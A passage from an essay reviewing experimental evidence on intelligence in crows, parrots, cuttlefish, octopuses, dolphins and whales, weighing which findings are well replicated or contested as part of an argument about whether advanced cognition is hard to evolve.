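A crow can use a tool skilfully while knowing little about why it works. One popular test is named after Aesop's fable of a thirsty crow that raises the water in a jug by dropping in stones. In 2014 Sarah Jelbert and colleagues found that New Caledonian crows dropped stones into a tube of water rather than a tube of sand, and preferred objects that sink to objects that float. The crows failed when the tubes differed in width, and when a hidden connection meant that a stone dropped into one tube raised the water in another.

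Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind re-examined experiments of this kind in 2017 and concluded that the birds had learned by trial and error. Laura Hennefield and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a 2018 meta-analysis. Each useful stone brings the food a little closer, so a bird can discover during the test which actions work. The crows' failure with the hidden connection doesn't show whether they understand water levels, because people who do would also find it confusing.

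Alex Taylor and colleagues tested whether New Caledonian crows that had only watched an object's movement produce food would then move the object themselves. The crows did not, whereas most two-year-old children did. Jacobs, von Bayern and colleagues (2015), in *Corvids create novel causal interventions after all*, disputed the conclusion that crows cannot do this. Nobody denies that the crows learn to solve the problems. As with planning, the disagreement is mainly about how much they understand.

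### Nested sequences, counted calls and shapes

Several recent studies of abstract thinking come from Andreas Nieder's laboratory at the University of Tübingen, which trains carrion crows to use touchscreens. In 2022 Diana Liao and colleagues tested whether two crows could learn a nested pattern, in which one pair of symbols sits inside another, as in { }. Human sentences also contain this kind of nesting, which some linguists consider a uniquely human ability. After learning to peck brackets in nested order, the crows often did the same with combinations they had not practised, about as well as children in an earlier study and better than macaques. They still often nested the symbols when the researchers added a third pair.

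Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot replied in 2023 that associative learning could explain the result. A crow might have learned, for instance, that certain brackets come early and that ")" usually follows "(" directly. If it starts with "[" and then pecks "(" and ")", the only bracket left is "]", and the sequence comes out nested. The crow could do this without understanding that one pair contains another. Success with many more symbols and much longer sequences would make this explanation less likely, but a crow might fail such a test because of limited memory.

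Liao and colleagues reported in 2024 that three carrion crows could control how many times they called. Each bird saw a coloured numeral or heard a sound that indicated whether to call one, two, three or four times, and then had to peck a key to show it had finished. The crows did better than chance, and their mistakes were usually close to the right number. The sound of the first call also predicted how many would follow, which suggests that the birds had set the number in advance. Most animals' calls are closely tied to emotion or immediate circumstances, so this degree of control is unusual. The crows had been trained extensively, however, and the study does not show that wild crows count their calls.

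In 2025 Philipp Schmidbauer, Madita Hahn and Nieder reported that two carrion crows noticed geometric regularity. The birds saw six shapes on a screen and earned food by pecking the one that differed from the rest. With four-sided shapes, they found the odd one more easily among squares and rectangles than among irregular figures. People show the same advantage, but baboons in an earlier study did not. The crows had learned the task with other shapes, so the researchers had not taught them to prefer right angles or parallel sides. The crows could still have been responding to something simpler, such as symmetry. We also can't conclude much about which species is more capable, because the study tested only two crows and the baboons had been trained differently.

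### Alex and other talking parrots

In 2019, Anastasia Krasheninnikova and colleagues tested three species of macaw and African grey parrots on the primate battery that Pika and colleagues also adapted for ravens. Overall, the parrots scored at chance in both the physical and the social tasks. Pika and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the testers may explain part of the contrast with the ravens, because the people who tested the ravens had also raised them, while those who tested the parrots had not.

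The low scores are surprising because the most famous case of parrot intelligence, Alex, was an African grey. Irene Pepperberg worked with him for 30 years, until his death in 2007. She taught him by having two people talk about objects in front of him, one as the trainer and the other as a student who competed with him for the trainer's attention. He learned English labels for about 50 objects, as well as colours, shapes and small numbers. When shown two objects, he could usually name the property that was the same or different, even if he had not seen the objects before. In a 1994 experiment, he correctly answered 83% of questions such as how many blue blocks there were in a collection of objects that varied in both colour and type.

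Unintended cues from people who knew the answer are unlikely to explain Alex's results as a whole, though they did explain those of the horse Clever Hans in the early 20th century. Pepperberg mixed different kinds of question in one session and used testers who had not trained Alex on that topic. He also had to say a specific word out of many, which is harder to cue than when to stop tapping a hoof. It is less clear how typical he was, but later work with another grey parrot, Griffin, suggests that he was not unique. In 2020 Hrag Pailian and colleagues tested Griffin on keeping track of coloured objects hidden under moving cups, and he equalled or beat Harvard undergraduates in most versions of the task. But both birds had spent years in intensive training with Pepperberg.

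### Keas and cockatoos

In 2020 Amalia Bastos and Alex Taylor tested whether keas can judge probabilities. Six birds learned that they could exchange black tokens, but not orange ones, for food. They then saw two transparent jars with different mixtures of tokens. An experimenter took one token from each jar, hiding the colours, and the bird chose a hand. The keas preferred the hand that had reached into the jar with the higher proportion of black tokens, even when both jars contained the same number of black tokens.

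Two further experiments make it less likely that the keas simply preferred one jar. In one, a barrier across each jar left only the top tokens within reach, and the keas considered the mixture above it. In the other, they took into account that an experimenter had earlier tended to pick black tokens. Apes can combine information about proportions, physical limits and people's preferences in similar tests. The kea experiments are well controlled, but they come from one small group, and other laboratories would need to repeat them to show how common the ability is.

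Goffin's cockatoos, small white parrots from Indonesia, are among the best evidence that birds can use tools flexibly without an obvious inherited specialisation for it. In 2023 Antonio Osuna-Mascaró and colleagues gave ten captive birds a box with a cashew behind a paper screen. To get the nut, a cockatoo had to punch through the screen with a short, pointed stick and then fish it out with a longer, flexible tool. Most of the birds worked this out, two of them in under a minute. In later tests, some carried both tools to a box that required both, and did so less often when one was enough.

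The birds carried both tools, which suggests that they treated them as a set, though they could have learned during the experiment when each was useful. In 2021 Mark O'Hara and colleagues reported some support from wild-caught Goffin's cockatoos, two of which made several kinds of wooden tool and used them in turn to open the stone of a tropical fruit. Few of the birds the researchers watched did this, so it is more likely to be an individual discovery than an inherited routine.

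Such discoveries can spread from bird to bird. Sulphur-crested cockatoos in Sydney open household bins by lifting the lid with the beak and walking along the rim until it falls back. Barbara Klump and colleagues surveyed residents and reported in 2021 that the behaviour had spread from three suburbs before 2018 to 44 by the end of 2019. It reached neighbouring suburbs first, and birds in different places used slightly different techniques. This suggests that the birds learned from one another, although the survey cannot rule out some independent discoveries. In 2025 Klump and colleagues described cockatoos in western Sydney that drink from public fountains by gripping and turning the handle with their feet and using their weight to hold it open. About 41% of recorded attempts succeeded. Both cases involve whole populations with no laboratory training, but they are evidence of invention and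 social learning more than of reasoning.

### Which findings are secure

In the table, "well replicated" means that separate groups of birds show the ability and researchers mostly agree on what the birds can do, even if they disagree about how the birds do it.

| Standing | Ability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Well replicated | Making and using tools in New Caledonian crows | Many studies of captive and wild birds |
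| Well replicated | Inventive problem solving in Goffin's cockatoos | Several experiments, with some support from wild birds |
| Well replicated | Social learning in crows and parrots | Evidence from several species, including the spread of bin opening |
| Contested | Planning for the future | Learned values or memories of a device might explain the choices |
| Contested | Understanding why tools and water levels work | Birds may learn by trial and error during the test |
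| Contested | Nested sequences | Two crows, with a plausible associative explanation |
| Contested | Overall equality with great apes | Eight ravens did well on a battery that monkeys also do well on, and parrots failed it |
| Resting on a few trained birds | Verbal labels and number concepts in grey parrots | Mainly Alex, with support from a few others |
| Resting on a few trained birds | Controlled numbers of calls and geometric regularity in crows | Three birds and two birds, from one laboratory |
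| Resting on a few trained birds | Statistical inference in keas | Six birds from one group |

The well-replicated findings show that some crows and parrots are flexible and inventive. The claim that they think at the level of great apes depends much more on the contested results. Many of the same objections apply to studies of apes, so if associative learning explained the results, it could lower the estimate of both groups' abilities without showing that birds are less intelligent than apes.

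## What octopuses and cuttlefish can do

Octopuses and cuttlefish would be the most informative intelligent animals, because their line split from ours so early. Mussini notes that the last common ancestor probably had no brain, so an inherited brain plan cannot explain why their intelligence resembles ours, though it might for birds.

The earlier worked example put 20% credence on a hard step between that ancestor and advanced cognition. Suppose half of that credence is on a step before the last common ancestor of birds and mammals, and half on a step after it. Clever crows rule out only the later step, which lowers total credence in hardness from 60% to 56%. Clever octopuses would rule out both and lower it to 50%, even if no bird had ever become intelligent. But this holds only if octopuses are about as capable as crows and apes, and researchers have run fewer and less varied experiments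 on them.

### Waiting for a better meal

*Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (Schnell, Boeckle and colleagues, 2021) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can have one marshmallow now or two after a wait. Six young cuttlefish each saw two clear chambers. One held a piece of king prawn that the animal could eat at once. The other held a live grass shrimp, which it preferred but could have only if it waited without eating the prawn. The researchers started with a ten-second delay and increased it by ten seconds at a time.

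Six of the eight cuttlefish took part, and all six waited for the shrimp. Their longest waits ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. In a control condition where the shrimp's chamber never opened, they took the prawn without waiting, so it is unlikely that the sight of a shrimp had simply put them off prawn. According to the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks*, apes, corvids and parrots also have relatively high self-control around food, while rats, chickens and pigeons find it much harder to wait.

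The cuttlefish also learned to associate one of two stimuli with food, and then to associate the other with food instead. Those that had waited longest for shrimp learned better, but six animals are too few to establish a link between self-control and intelligence. Some cuttlefish might also have done well at both tasks because they paid more attention to the equipment.

In *Clever cuttlefish show advanced self-control, like chimps and crows* (The Conversation), Schnell suggested that this patience comes from how cuttlefish feed. They spend much of their time camouflaged and motionless, and moving to hunt exposes them to predators. If so, the test may have suited an inherited habit of sitting still, much as food-storing tests suit jays. Nobody yet knows whether cuttlefish show the same restraint in tasks unrelated to catching prey.

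### What, where and when

Schnell, Clayton and colleagues (2021) tested whether cuttlefish could remember a particular meal (*Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish*). Psychologists call an animal's memory for what happened, where and when "episodic-like" rather than "episodic" because no experiment can show whether the animal consciously relives the event, as people do.

Six cuttlefish aged 10 months and six aged 22 months, the older group close to the end of their natural lives, first learned how long two foods took to return. Prawn meat returned after one hour, and live shrimp, which nearly all of them preferred, after three. In the test, the researchers put two identical markers, one for each food, in new places each day. The cuttlefish ate one of the foods, and the markers reappeared either one or three hours later. The right choice was the prawn's marker after one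 hour and the shrimp's after three. The researchers added the food only after the animal had chosen, so it could not see or smell which marker was correct.

Both age groups reached the pass mark of eight correct choices in ten consecutive trials, and the older animals reached it sooner. The mark is fairly lenient, because an animal choosing at random would score eight or more in about 5% of sets of ten trials, and would pass eventually if testing went on long enough. But the cuttlefish had also passed a similar stage in training, and a separate task supports the finding that they keep track of time. Twelve other cuttlefish learned that food appeared in one place at nine o'clock, in another at noon and in a third at three. When the researchers skipped the earlier feeds, nearly all the animals still went to the right place for the time of day, so they had not just memorised the order.

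*Cuttlefish retrieve whether they smelt or saw a previously encountered item* (2020) describes another memory test. Over an average of 56 trials, cuttlefish learned to approach one patterned panel after seeing a crab and another after smelling one. They then saw or smelled a crab and had to wait before the panels appeared. All chose correctly after an hour, and most did after three hours. They may have remembered how they had sensed the crab, or they may have chosen a panel straight away and remembered that choice.

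These experiments are good evidence that cuttlefish have flexible, detailed memories, but weak evidence that they match great apes. Schnell and Clayton's team list rats and zebrafish among the animals that have passed tests of episodic-like memory, and cite a 2020 study that found no sign of it in great apes. Since zebrafish pass these tests and great apes may fail them, the tests do not measure the kind of intelligence at issue here. Cuttlefish could also pass the "when" part using a simple cue such as hunger, which grows with the time since the last meal.

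### Coconut shells, puzzle boxes and reversals

The best-known case of tool use in octopuses comes from Indonesia, where Julian Finn, Tom Tregenza and Mark Norman watched more than 20 veined octopuses during over 500 hours of diving. In 2009 they reported that some of the octopuses stacked halves of discarded coconut shells under their bodies and carried them up to 20 metres, walking stiffly on the tips of their arms. Later the octopuses climbed inside the shells, sometimes closing two halves around themselves.

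The shells don't protect an octopus while it is carrying them, and they make it slower and easier to see. Finn and colleagues therefore argued that the octopuses were putting up with these disadvantages to have shelter later. That resembles planning, but a species can evolve a habit of collecting shelters without any individual thinking about the future, as birds can evolve nest-building. Veined octopuses probably used large clam shells in the same way before people began throwing coconuts into the sea. The field observations can't replace a controlled test, which would offer shells to octopuses that expect to need shelter and to others that don't.

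*Pull or Push?* (2016) describes seven common octopuses that had to get an L-shaped container of food through a tight hole in a clear partition. Pulling alone would jam it, so they also had to push or let go. The experimenters then changed the container's starting position, made the partition opaque and finally varied the position at random. All seven octopuses mastered every version, slowing down at each change and then recovering quickly. This suggests that they were adapting a skill instead of repeating a fixed sequence of movements, though they could still have found each solution by trial and error.

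How well octopuses learn in experiments depends heavily on how researchers teach them. Octopuses had a reputation for reversal learning, in which the rewarded and unrewarded choices keep swapping and a flexible animal gets faster at adjusting. Bublitz, Weinhold and colleagues (2017), in *Reconsideration of Serial Visual Reversal Learning in Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)*, pointed out that earlier experimenters had given extra training after each swap, used strong punishment or perhaps given away the answer by accident. Bublitz, Dehnhardt and Hanke (2021), in *Reversal of a Spatial Discrimination Task in the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)*, tested a simple choice between left and right. Most octopuses never learned even the first version when food was the only feedback. When a visual signal also marked each mistake, they learned it within a few sessions and made fewer and fewer errors over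 several reversals. An octopus's failure may therefore reflect the training more than the animal's ability, but the early successes are also less certain than they seemed.

### Learning from others and hunting with fish

In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto reported that octopuses can learn by watching. They trained some octopuses to attack either a red or a white ball. Octopuses are probably colour-blind, but the balls also differed in brightness. Untrained octopuses watched four of these attacks from the next tank. In five tests without any reward, they mostly attacked the ball they had seen attacked, and they still did so five days later. The watchers also seemed to learn faster than the octopuses trained with food.

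Critics objected that watching might only have drawn the observers' attention to one of the balls, without teaching them what to do with it. Attempts to extend or repeat the finding have had mixed results. In 1995 Fiorito and Raymond Chichery used the same method to show that octopuses with damage to the vertical lobe learned less from watching, a comparison that depended on intact octopuses showing the effect. But Jean Boal and colleagues found in 2000 that watching others did not explain why cuttlefish improved at catching crabs. Eduardo Sampaio and colleagues later reported that newly hatched cuttlefish gave up attacking unreachable prey sooner if they had watched another hatchling try. The 1992 result has not been refuted, but the evidence for it is much weaker than its fame suggests.

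*Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups* (2024), also led by Sampaio, describes how wild day octopuses, which otherwise live alone, hunt alongside several species of fish. The team reconstructed the animals' movements in three dimensions from underwater video and also ran field experiments. The fish, especially goatfish, explored and influenced where the group went, while the octopus largely determined whether and when the group moved. Octopuses sometimes punched fish, and the make-up of the group affected how often.

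An octopus that adjusts to several fish partners at once is behaving flexibly in a natural setting, which is hard to show in a laboratory. It could do this without understanding what the fish intend, by learning that prey tends to hide where goatfish stop and that a fish it punches moves away.

### A false arm and arm signals

In a 2025 study, Sumire Kawashima and Yuzuru Ikeda hid one of an octopus's arms behind a barrier, placed a soft artificial arm in view and stroked both at the same time. When they pinched the artificial arm, octopuses often changed colour, drew back or fled, as if it were their own. The effect disappeared when the strokes were not synchronised. People respond in much the same way to a rubber hand, but mice also do so with an artificial tail, so the illusion is better evidence about how brains combine sight and touch than about intelligence.

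In a preprint, Sophie Cohen-Bodénès and Peter Neri described four arm movements that cuttlefish make at one another. Cuttlefish that watched videos of the movements often waved back, and did so more when the video was upright. The movements may be signals, but their meaning is unknown. *The Inner Lives of Cephalopods* (Schnell, Farndale Wright and Clayton, 2023) reviews the evidence on whether cephalopods are aware of themselves, of others and of time, and identifies behaviours in all three areas that still need experiments.

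### How the evidence compares with that for apes and crows

In a 2021 review, *How intelligent is a cephalopod?*, Schnell, Amodio, Boeckle and Clayton judged cephalopods by the standards researchers use for apes and crows. They concluded that cephalopods have highly developed perception, learning and memory, which more complex abilities require. Claims that cephalopods plan, reason about causes or understand what others know rested largely on anecdotes.

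The reviewers warned against treating flexible behaviour as proof of complex thinking, because simpler processes can also produce it. For example, an octopus that puts out a lamp by squirting water at it may have discovered the effect by accident. They proposed experiments to distinguish complex thinking from simpler processes, based on tests already given to apes and birds. The crow planning test is a good model, because a bird could not pass it just by preferring useful objects. The observations of octopuses carrying coconut shells have no such control.

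Apes and crows have not passed every test convincingly either. Lind's model showed that learned values can explain much of the best-known evidence for planning in both. But supporters and critics of animal planning have spent two decades ruling out simple explanations for crows' behavior, and that work has barely begun for cephalopods. Some of the gap in results may close when it is done.

### Short lives and little company

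Cephalopods are also a problem for the main theories of why intelligence evolves. Large brains need a lot of energy and take time to develop. According to one theory, they make up for this by helping animals survive dangers, so large brains and long lives should evolve together. According to another, intelligence evolved to deal with the demands of group living. Apes, crows, parrots and dolphins fit both theories fairly well.

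Some cephalopods live for up to two years and others for only a few months (The New York Times, 2018). Males and females part soon after mating, and neither raises the young, although female octopuses usually guard their eggs and die around the time they hatch. To explain how intelligence evolved in such short-lived animals, Piero Amodio and colleagues proposed in *Grow Smart and Die Young* (2019) that losing the shell made quick learning more valuable and also led to shorter lives. In their account, predators killed so many of the unprotected adults that natural selection favoured fast growth and a single breeding season over delayed reproduction. Harder foraging and competition for mates may have added to the pressure. A brain's benefits can outweigh its demands even in a short life if the animal depends on it from the day it hatches.

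Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, tested a related idea on data from 79 species. They used a mathematical model in which brains have drawbacks but store useful knowledge, which animals get either from their own experience or from one another. The model's creators designed it with social animals in mind, but it unexpectedly predicted that solitary animals can also evolve large brains if their environment is complex and rich in food and they can learn for themselves how to get it.

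As predicted, cephalopod species that live in shallow water or on the sea floor had larger brains, and measures of sociality showed no such relationship. Basava and colleagues had registered their predictions in advance, but they stress that the correlations don't show that habitat caused the difference, and other ecological theories predict the same pattern. Brain size is also an imperfect guide to behaviour. Not all cephalopods are solitary, either. Mussini points out that some squid spend their whole lives in groups and that gloomy octopuses live close together and interact often.

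If cephalopods are as clever as crows, there are at least two routes to advanced cognition, and neither long life nor a complex society is necessary. Intelligence would then be easier to evolve than the traditional theories imply, because a route would be open to many more kinds of animal. But the second route could still be difficult, since small, short-lived, solitary predators are extremely common and very few of them are candidates for great-ape intelligence.

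Cephalopods' short lives can also be a reason to doubt that they are highly intelligent, if there is good reason to think that high intelligence requires a long life. Perhaps solitary animals can evolve excellent learning and memory but not all the abilities of crows. Current experiments fit that possibility about as well as they fit the view that cephalopods are as intelligent as crows.

### A lower grade than crows

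*Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) rejects this kind of comparison. It argues that an animal's body and senses shape what it knows and how it knows it, so looking for lesser degrees of human abilities in an octopus is uninformative. This is a good reason not to read low scores on ape tests as a lack of intelligence. But it does not help the case for counting octopuses as a second origin of intelligence, which depends on their abilities being similar enough to our ancestors' to show how hard those were to evolve.

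On present evidence, cephalopods should count as an origin of intelligence, but at a lower grade than crows. They meet the learning and memory parts of the definition of advanced animal cognition reasonably well. Their problem solving is also flexible, but researchers have not shown that it matches that of New Caledonian crows, which build compound tools, or cockatoos, which work out which two tools a box requires. The strongest evidence also comes from two different groups, with most of the work on memory and self-control done on cuttlefish and the work on puzzle boxes and coconut shells done on octopuses. The two groups probably developed much of their intelligence separately, so combining their achievements could overstate what either can do.

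Even a lower-grade origin shows that a lineage could get from a brainless or nearly brainless worm to flexible learning and detailed memory without inheriting anything from the first vertebrates. But there could still have been a hard step, early in vertebrate history, towards something that crows and apes share and octopuses lack. In the worked example, the credence that intelligence is hard to evolve would therefore be between the 56% supported by crows alone and the 50% that fully crow-like octopuses would justify.

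## What dolphins and whales can do

Dolphins inherited their neocortex from an ancestor they share with us, so they add little to what crows already show about hard steps. But Shulman and Bostrom also worry that a crow's kind of brain might be impossible to extend to human level, and this is less of a concern for dolphins, whose brains have the same basic parts as ours.

Researchers have tested dolphins much more carefully since Moravec ranked them close to people, but they have tested very few. Many of the best-known results come from eight bottlenose dolphins that the psychologist Louis Herman and his colleagues studied in Honolulu over 34 years.

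### Commands in gestures and sounds

Herman (2010), in *What Laboratory Research has Told Us about Dolphin Cognition*, describes a dolphin named Kea that learned sounds for three objects and three actions, and could then carry out two-word commands such as "ball touch". The project stopped in 1977, when two recently dismissed tank cleaners took Kea and another dolphin and left them in the ocean, where they almost certainly died.

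Herman started again with two young females, Akeakamai and Phoenix, and reported in 1984 that both understood commands whose meaning depended on word order. Trainers signaled to Akeakamai with arm and hand gestures. They gave the destination first, then the thing to move, then the action, so "ball hoop fetch" meant "take the hoop to the ball" and "hoop ball fetch" meant the reverse. Phoenix's commands were computer-generated sounds that gave the thing first, then the action, then the destination. With about 50 words, the trainers could give more than 1,000 commands, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Thinking About Dolphins*. In one test, Akeakamai carried out 23 of 24 commands correctly (Los Angeles Times' *Dolphins Are Getting the Word From Trainers*, 1986).

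Herman's team also gave commands that broke the rules. When they told Akeakamai to take a window of the tank to a surfboard, she usually stayed where she was and stared at the trainer, and she never tried to move the window. When they gave her "person ball hoop fetch", which has one object too many, she typically picked out a valid command, such as taking the hoop to the person, even though those two words were not next to each other.

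In another experiment, Akeakamai was asked with gestures whether a particular object was in her tank, and she pressed one of two paddles to answer yes or no. With one object in the tank, she was right on 92% of 36 trials when the answer was yes and on 94% of 18 trials when it was no. With three objects, her scores fell to 72% and 78%. She therefore seems to have connected each gesture with a particular object even when the object was absent.

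These results are good evidence of flexible rule learning, but weaker evidence of anything like human language. A dolphin could follow the commands by learning which position in a sequence indicates the destination and which indicates the object to move. Ronald Schusterman preferred this kind of explanation for his own results with sea lions, described in Gisiner and Schusterman's *Combinatorial Relationships Learned by a Language-Trained Sea Lion*. In 2013 John Pilley reported that Chaser, a border collie, could also distinguish "take A to B" from "take B to A". Dolphins have produced much less than they have understood. *Vocal mimicry of computer-generated sounds and vocal labeling of objects* (1984) describes a dolphin that learned to imitate artificial sounds and use some of them as names for objects, but no dolphin has combined such names into sentences.

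### Memory and problem solving

The dolphin Kea had an excellent memory for sounds. In one series of tests, she heard an unfamiliar sound and had to pick it out after a delay. She made only three mistakes with the last 175 sounds, although the delays eventually reached two minutes. She could remember four or five sounds from a list, slightly fewer than people usually can.

The dolphin Kea also got better at solving new problems of the same kind with practice. Each problem presented two sounds, only one of which brought a reward, so a single try was enough to work out the answer. By the final set of problems, she chose correctly on about 93% of second tries, which equaled or exceeded the best results for primates. In earlier attempts, before Herman changed the method, Kea and two other dolphins had shown no reliable improvement. As with octopuses, a poor result may be due more to the training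 than to the animal's ability.

Akeakamai and Phoenix also obeyed a trainer's commands on a television screen the first time they saw television. Akeakamai carried out 12 of 14 commands and Phoenix 18 of 19. Most animals, including many chimpanzees, have trouble treating a television picture as a view of something real.

There is less evidence of inventive problem solving in dolphins and whales than in crows and cockatoos. In 2009 Stan Kuczaj and colleagues described two dolphins that could get fish by dropping weights into a box. When the weights were far from the box, the dolphins began carrying several at once instead of one at a time. In a 2018 study by Kelly Jaakkola and colleagues, pairs of dolphins had to press two underwater buttons at nearly the same moment. When trainers released one dolphin up to 20 seconds after the other, the first learned to wait. Both results suggest that dolphins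 can adjust to what a task requires, though they could have learned by trial and error during the experiments.

### Marks in a mirror

Psychologists often test whether an animal recognises itself by putting a mark on its body that it can see only in a mirror. A chimpanzee that understands the reflection will touch the mark. Dolphins cannot do this, so researchers have to judge from a dolphin's movements whether it is looking at the mark.

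Reiss and Marino tested two captive males, aged 13 and 17, in *Mirror self-recognition in the bottlenose dolphin* (2001). With visible marks, the dolphins spent time at the mirror in positions that exposed the marked parts of their bodies. Sham marks, which felt similar but left no colour, controlled for the sensation of being touched. Critics replied that a dolphin twisting in front of a mirror might be playing or reacting to another dolphin, and that the observers' classifications were subjective.

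In *Through the looking glass*, Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues (2022) designed a test that needed less interpretation. They put dye around both eyes of four dolphins, either transparent around both or yellow around one and transparent around the other, and measured how long each side faced the mirror. Three males tended to swim anticlockwise, which turned their right eyes towards the mirror. This preference reversed when the yellow mark was around the left eye. One of the males made little use of the mirror, but turned his marked side towards the underside of the water surface, which also reflects.

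The looks were short, about 1.5 seconds on average, but the results are more convincing than those of 2001. The researchers also checked whether two of the dolphins were simply interested in yellow marks, and found that they didn't look longer at a companion with one. The evidence for other cetaceans is weaker. *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)* (Mildener, Buchman and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses recordings of four belugas from 2001. Two seemed to examine themselves in the mirror, and one of those passed only one of a long series of mark tests.

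Even a clear pass on the mirror test is weak evidence that an animal matches great apes overall, because cleaner wrasse, which are small fish, have shown some of the same behaviour. Researchers also disagree about whether the test requires self-awareness or only the ability to match what an animal sees with what it feels its body doing.

### Whistles that work like names

A bottlenose dolphin develops its own signature whistle early in life, often by modifying whistles it hears. In *Signature whistle shape conveys identity information to bottlenose dolphins*, Janik, Sayigh and Wells (2006) found that other dolphins recognise the whistle's pattern of rising and falling pitch, even in an artificial version without the caller's voice. In 2013 Jason Bruck reported that captive dolphins still responded to the whistles of former companions after up to 20 years apart.

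King and Janik (2013), in *Bottlenose dolphins can use learned vocal labels to address each other*, tested whether dolphins also answer to their own whistles. They followed wild groups off eastern Scotland, recorded a signature whistle and played it back, usually as a synthetic copy. A dolphin replied with the same whistle after 8 of 12 copies, but after only 2 of 12 whistles from other dolphins in the same population and none of 10 from a different population.

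The groups averaged about a dozen animals, and King and Janik could not tell which one had replied, so another dolphin might have copied its companion's whistle. They considered this unlikely because wild dolphins copied whistles only about 0.2 times a minute in earlier studies, whereas matching whistles followed the playbacks at 1.83 a minute. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on dolphins copying at their usual rate just after an unusual sound.

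The experiment tested how dolphins respond to a copy, not whether they normally call one another this way. *Vocal copying of individually distinctive signature whistles in bottlenose dolphins* (King, Sayigh and colleagues, 2013) reports that copying occurred mainly between close companions, such as mothers and calves or allied males, when they were apart. That fits the idea that dolphins use copies to contact a particular dolphin. But a dolphin might learn that a certain whistle brings a certain companion without thinking of the whistle as a name.

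King and Janik thought dolphins might be the only non-human mammals with learned labels for individuals. In 2024, Pardo, Fristrup and colleagues reported similar behaviour in elephants (*African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls*), and other researchers reported it in marmosets. The elephants' calls may be closer to human names, because they do not appear to imitate the animal being called. Marmosets are small monkeys that aren't considered as intelligent as great apes, so name-like calls probably don't require great-ape intelligence.

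### Tools, alliances and traditions

Field studies cover many more animals. In Shark Bay, Western Australia, some bottlenose dolphins wear sponges over their beaks while they search the sea floor for hidden fish. The sponge protects the beak from sharp objects. In 2005 Michael Krützen and colleagues compared the dolphins' genes and family relationships and concluded that calves mostly learn the technique from their mothers. Dolphins without sponges use some of the same deep channels, so habitat alone does not explain which dolphins use sponges.

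Some dolphins in the same bay trap fish in large empty shells, lift the shells to the surface and shake the fish into their mouths. Sonja Wild and colleagues recorded 42 cases involving 19 dolphins between 2007 and 2018. In 2020 they reported that the behaviour's spread fitted learning from companions better than inheritance, shared habitat or learning from mothers. This finding comes from a statistical model of a rare behaviour, so it is less secure than the evidence about sponges.

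Male dolphins in Shark Bay cooperate at several levels. Two or three males work together to keep a female from leaving. These small groups belong to larger alliances of 4 to 14 males that help each other take females from rivals or defend their own. Some of the larger alliances also cooperate with one another. Richard Connor and colleagues reported in 2022 that males with more connections to other alliances spent more time with females. A male has to keep track of many partners and rivals, but he might do this by remembering who has helped him, without understanding the whole network.

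Orca populations have their own calls and hunting methods. In the north-eastern Pacific, some orcas eat fish and others eat seals and other mammals, and the two kinds rarely mix even where they share the same waters. Mussini notes that orca traditions may have lasted long enough to influence orcas' genetic evolution, as human culture did in humans. That possibility makes it harder to tell which differences are cultural and which are inherited, and in 2024 some researchers proposed that the fish-eaters and mammal-eaters are different species.

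Changes within one population are clearer evidence of social learning. In 1980, observers saw a humpback whale off New England strike the water with its tail before feeding in the usual way, with a net of bubbles. Jenny Allen and colleagues reported in 2013 that by 2007 the behaviour had spread to more than a third of the population, mostly between whales that spent time together.

### Patterns in whale calls

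Sperm whales exchange short patterns of clicks known as codas. In 2024 Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues analysed 8,719 codas from whales near Dominica, which researchers had previously sorted into 21 types. Sharma's team described each coda by its rhythm, its overall speed, gradual changes in length from one coda to the next, and whether it had an extra click. The whales combined 18 rhythms and five speeds with the other two features, producing far more distinguishable codas than the earlier classification recognised. The team called this system a "phonetic alphabet".

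Gašper Beguš and colleagues later examined the sound of the clicks as well as their timing. They found two main patterns in how the clicks' energy was spread across frequencies, and compared them to the vowels "a" and "i". Some codas moved between patterns, as diphthongs do in speech. They argued that whales control these patterns and exchange them in conversation. If so, codas could carry more information than their timing alone. But the patterns could also depend on the whale's mood, or on how its body produces the sound.

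Humpback song has another kind of structure. In a 2025 study, Inbal Arnon, Simon Kirby, Ellen Garland and colleagues analyzed eight years of song recordings using a method based on how babies find words in speech. The sound "ty" often follows "pre", as in "pretty baby", but many sounds can follow "ty", so a listener can guess that a word ends there. The researchers divided the recordings wherever the next sound became harder to predict.

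The resulting pieces followed Zipf's law, a pattern common in human languages. The most frequent piece occurs about twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third. More frequent pieces also tended to be shorter. Arnon and colleagues suggested that both languages and whale songs develop these patterns because individuals learn them from one another, and sequences with such patterns are easier to learn.

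None of this shows that whale sounds have meanings. Someone who types at random, including the space bar, will produce "words" that roughly follow Zipf's law, with the short ones most common. Music also has repeated units that combine according to rules, but a melody doesn't have to refer to anything. And a large set of possible codas shows only how much information whales could send, rather than how much they actually send.

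To find out what a call means, researchers need to know when animals make it and how others respond. *First evidence for widespread sharing of stereotyped non-signature whistle types* (Sayigh, Janik and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt with dolphins in Florida. The researchers identified more than 20 whistle types that several dolphins shared. When they played one of these, the target dolphin moved away in all six trials where its response was visible, whereas copies of a dolphin's own whistle usually drew it closer. The shared whistle may therefore be an alarm. Six trials are too few to settle the question, but they are better evidence of meaning than any count of sound combinations.

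### Why cetacean brains are large

In 2006 the neuroscientist Paul Manger proposed that cetaceans evolved large brains to keep warm. Water draws heat from the body much faster than air does, and a brain needs a steady temperature. Manger argued that cetacean brains contain an unusually high proportion of glia (cells that support neurons and, in his view, produce heat). He also argued that the brains grew larger when the oceans cooled about 32 million years ago. He thought researchers had greatly exaggerated cetacean intelligence.

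Lori Marino and colleagues replied in *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* (2007). They pointed to dolphins' performance with mirrors and artificial languages, and to an experiment in which dolphins could indicate that they were unsure which of two sounds was higher. They published a longer reply the next year. In 2009 Caio Maximino tested Manger's idea across living species and found no relationship between water temperature and relative brain size after accounting for how closely the species were related.

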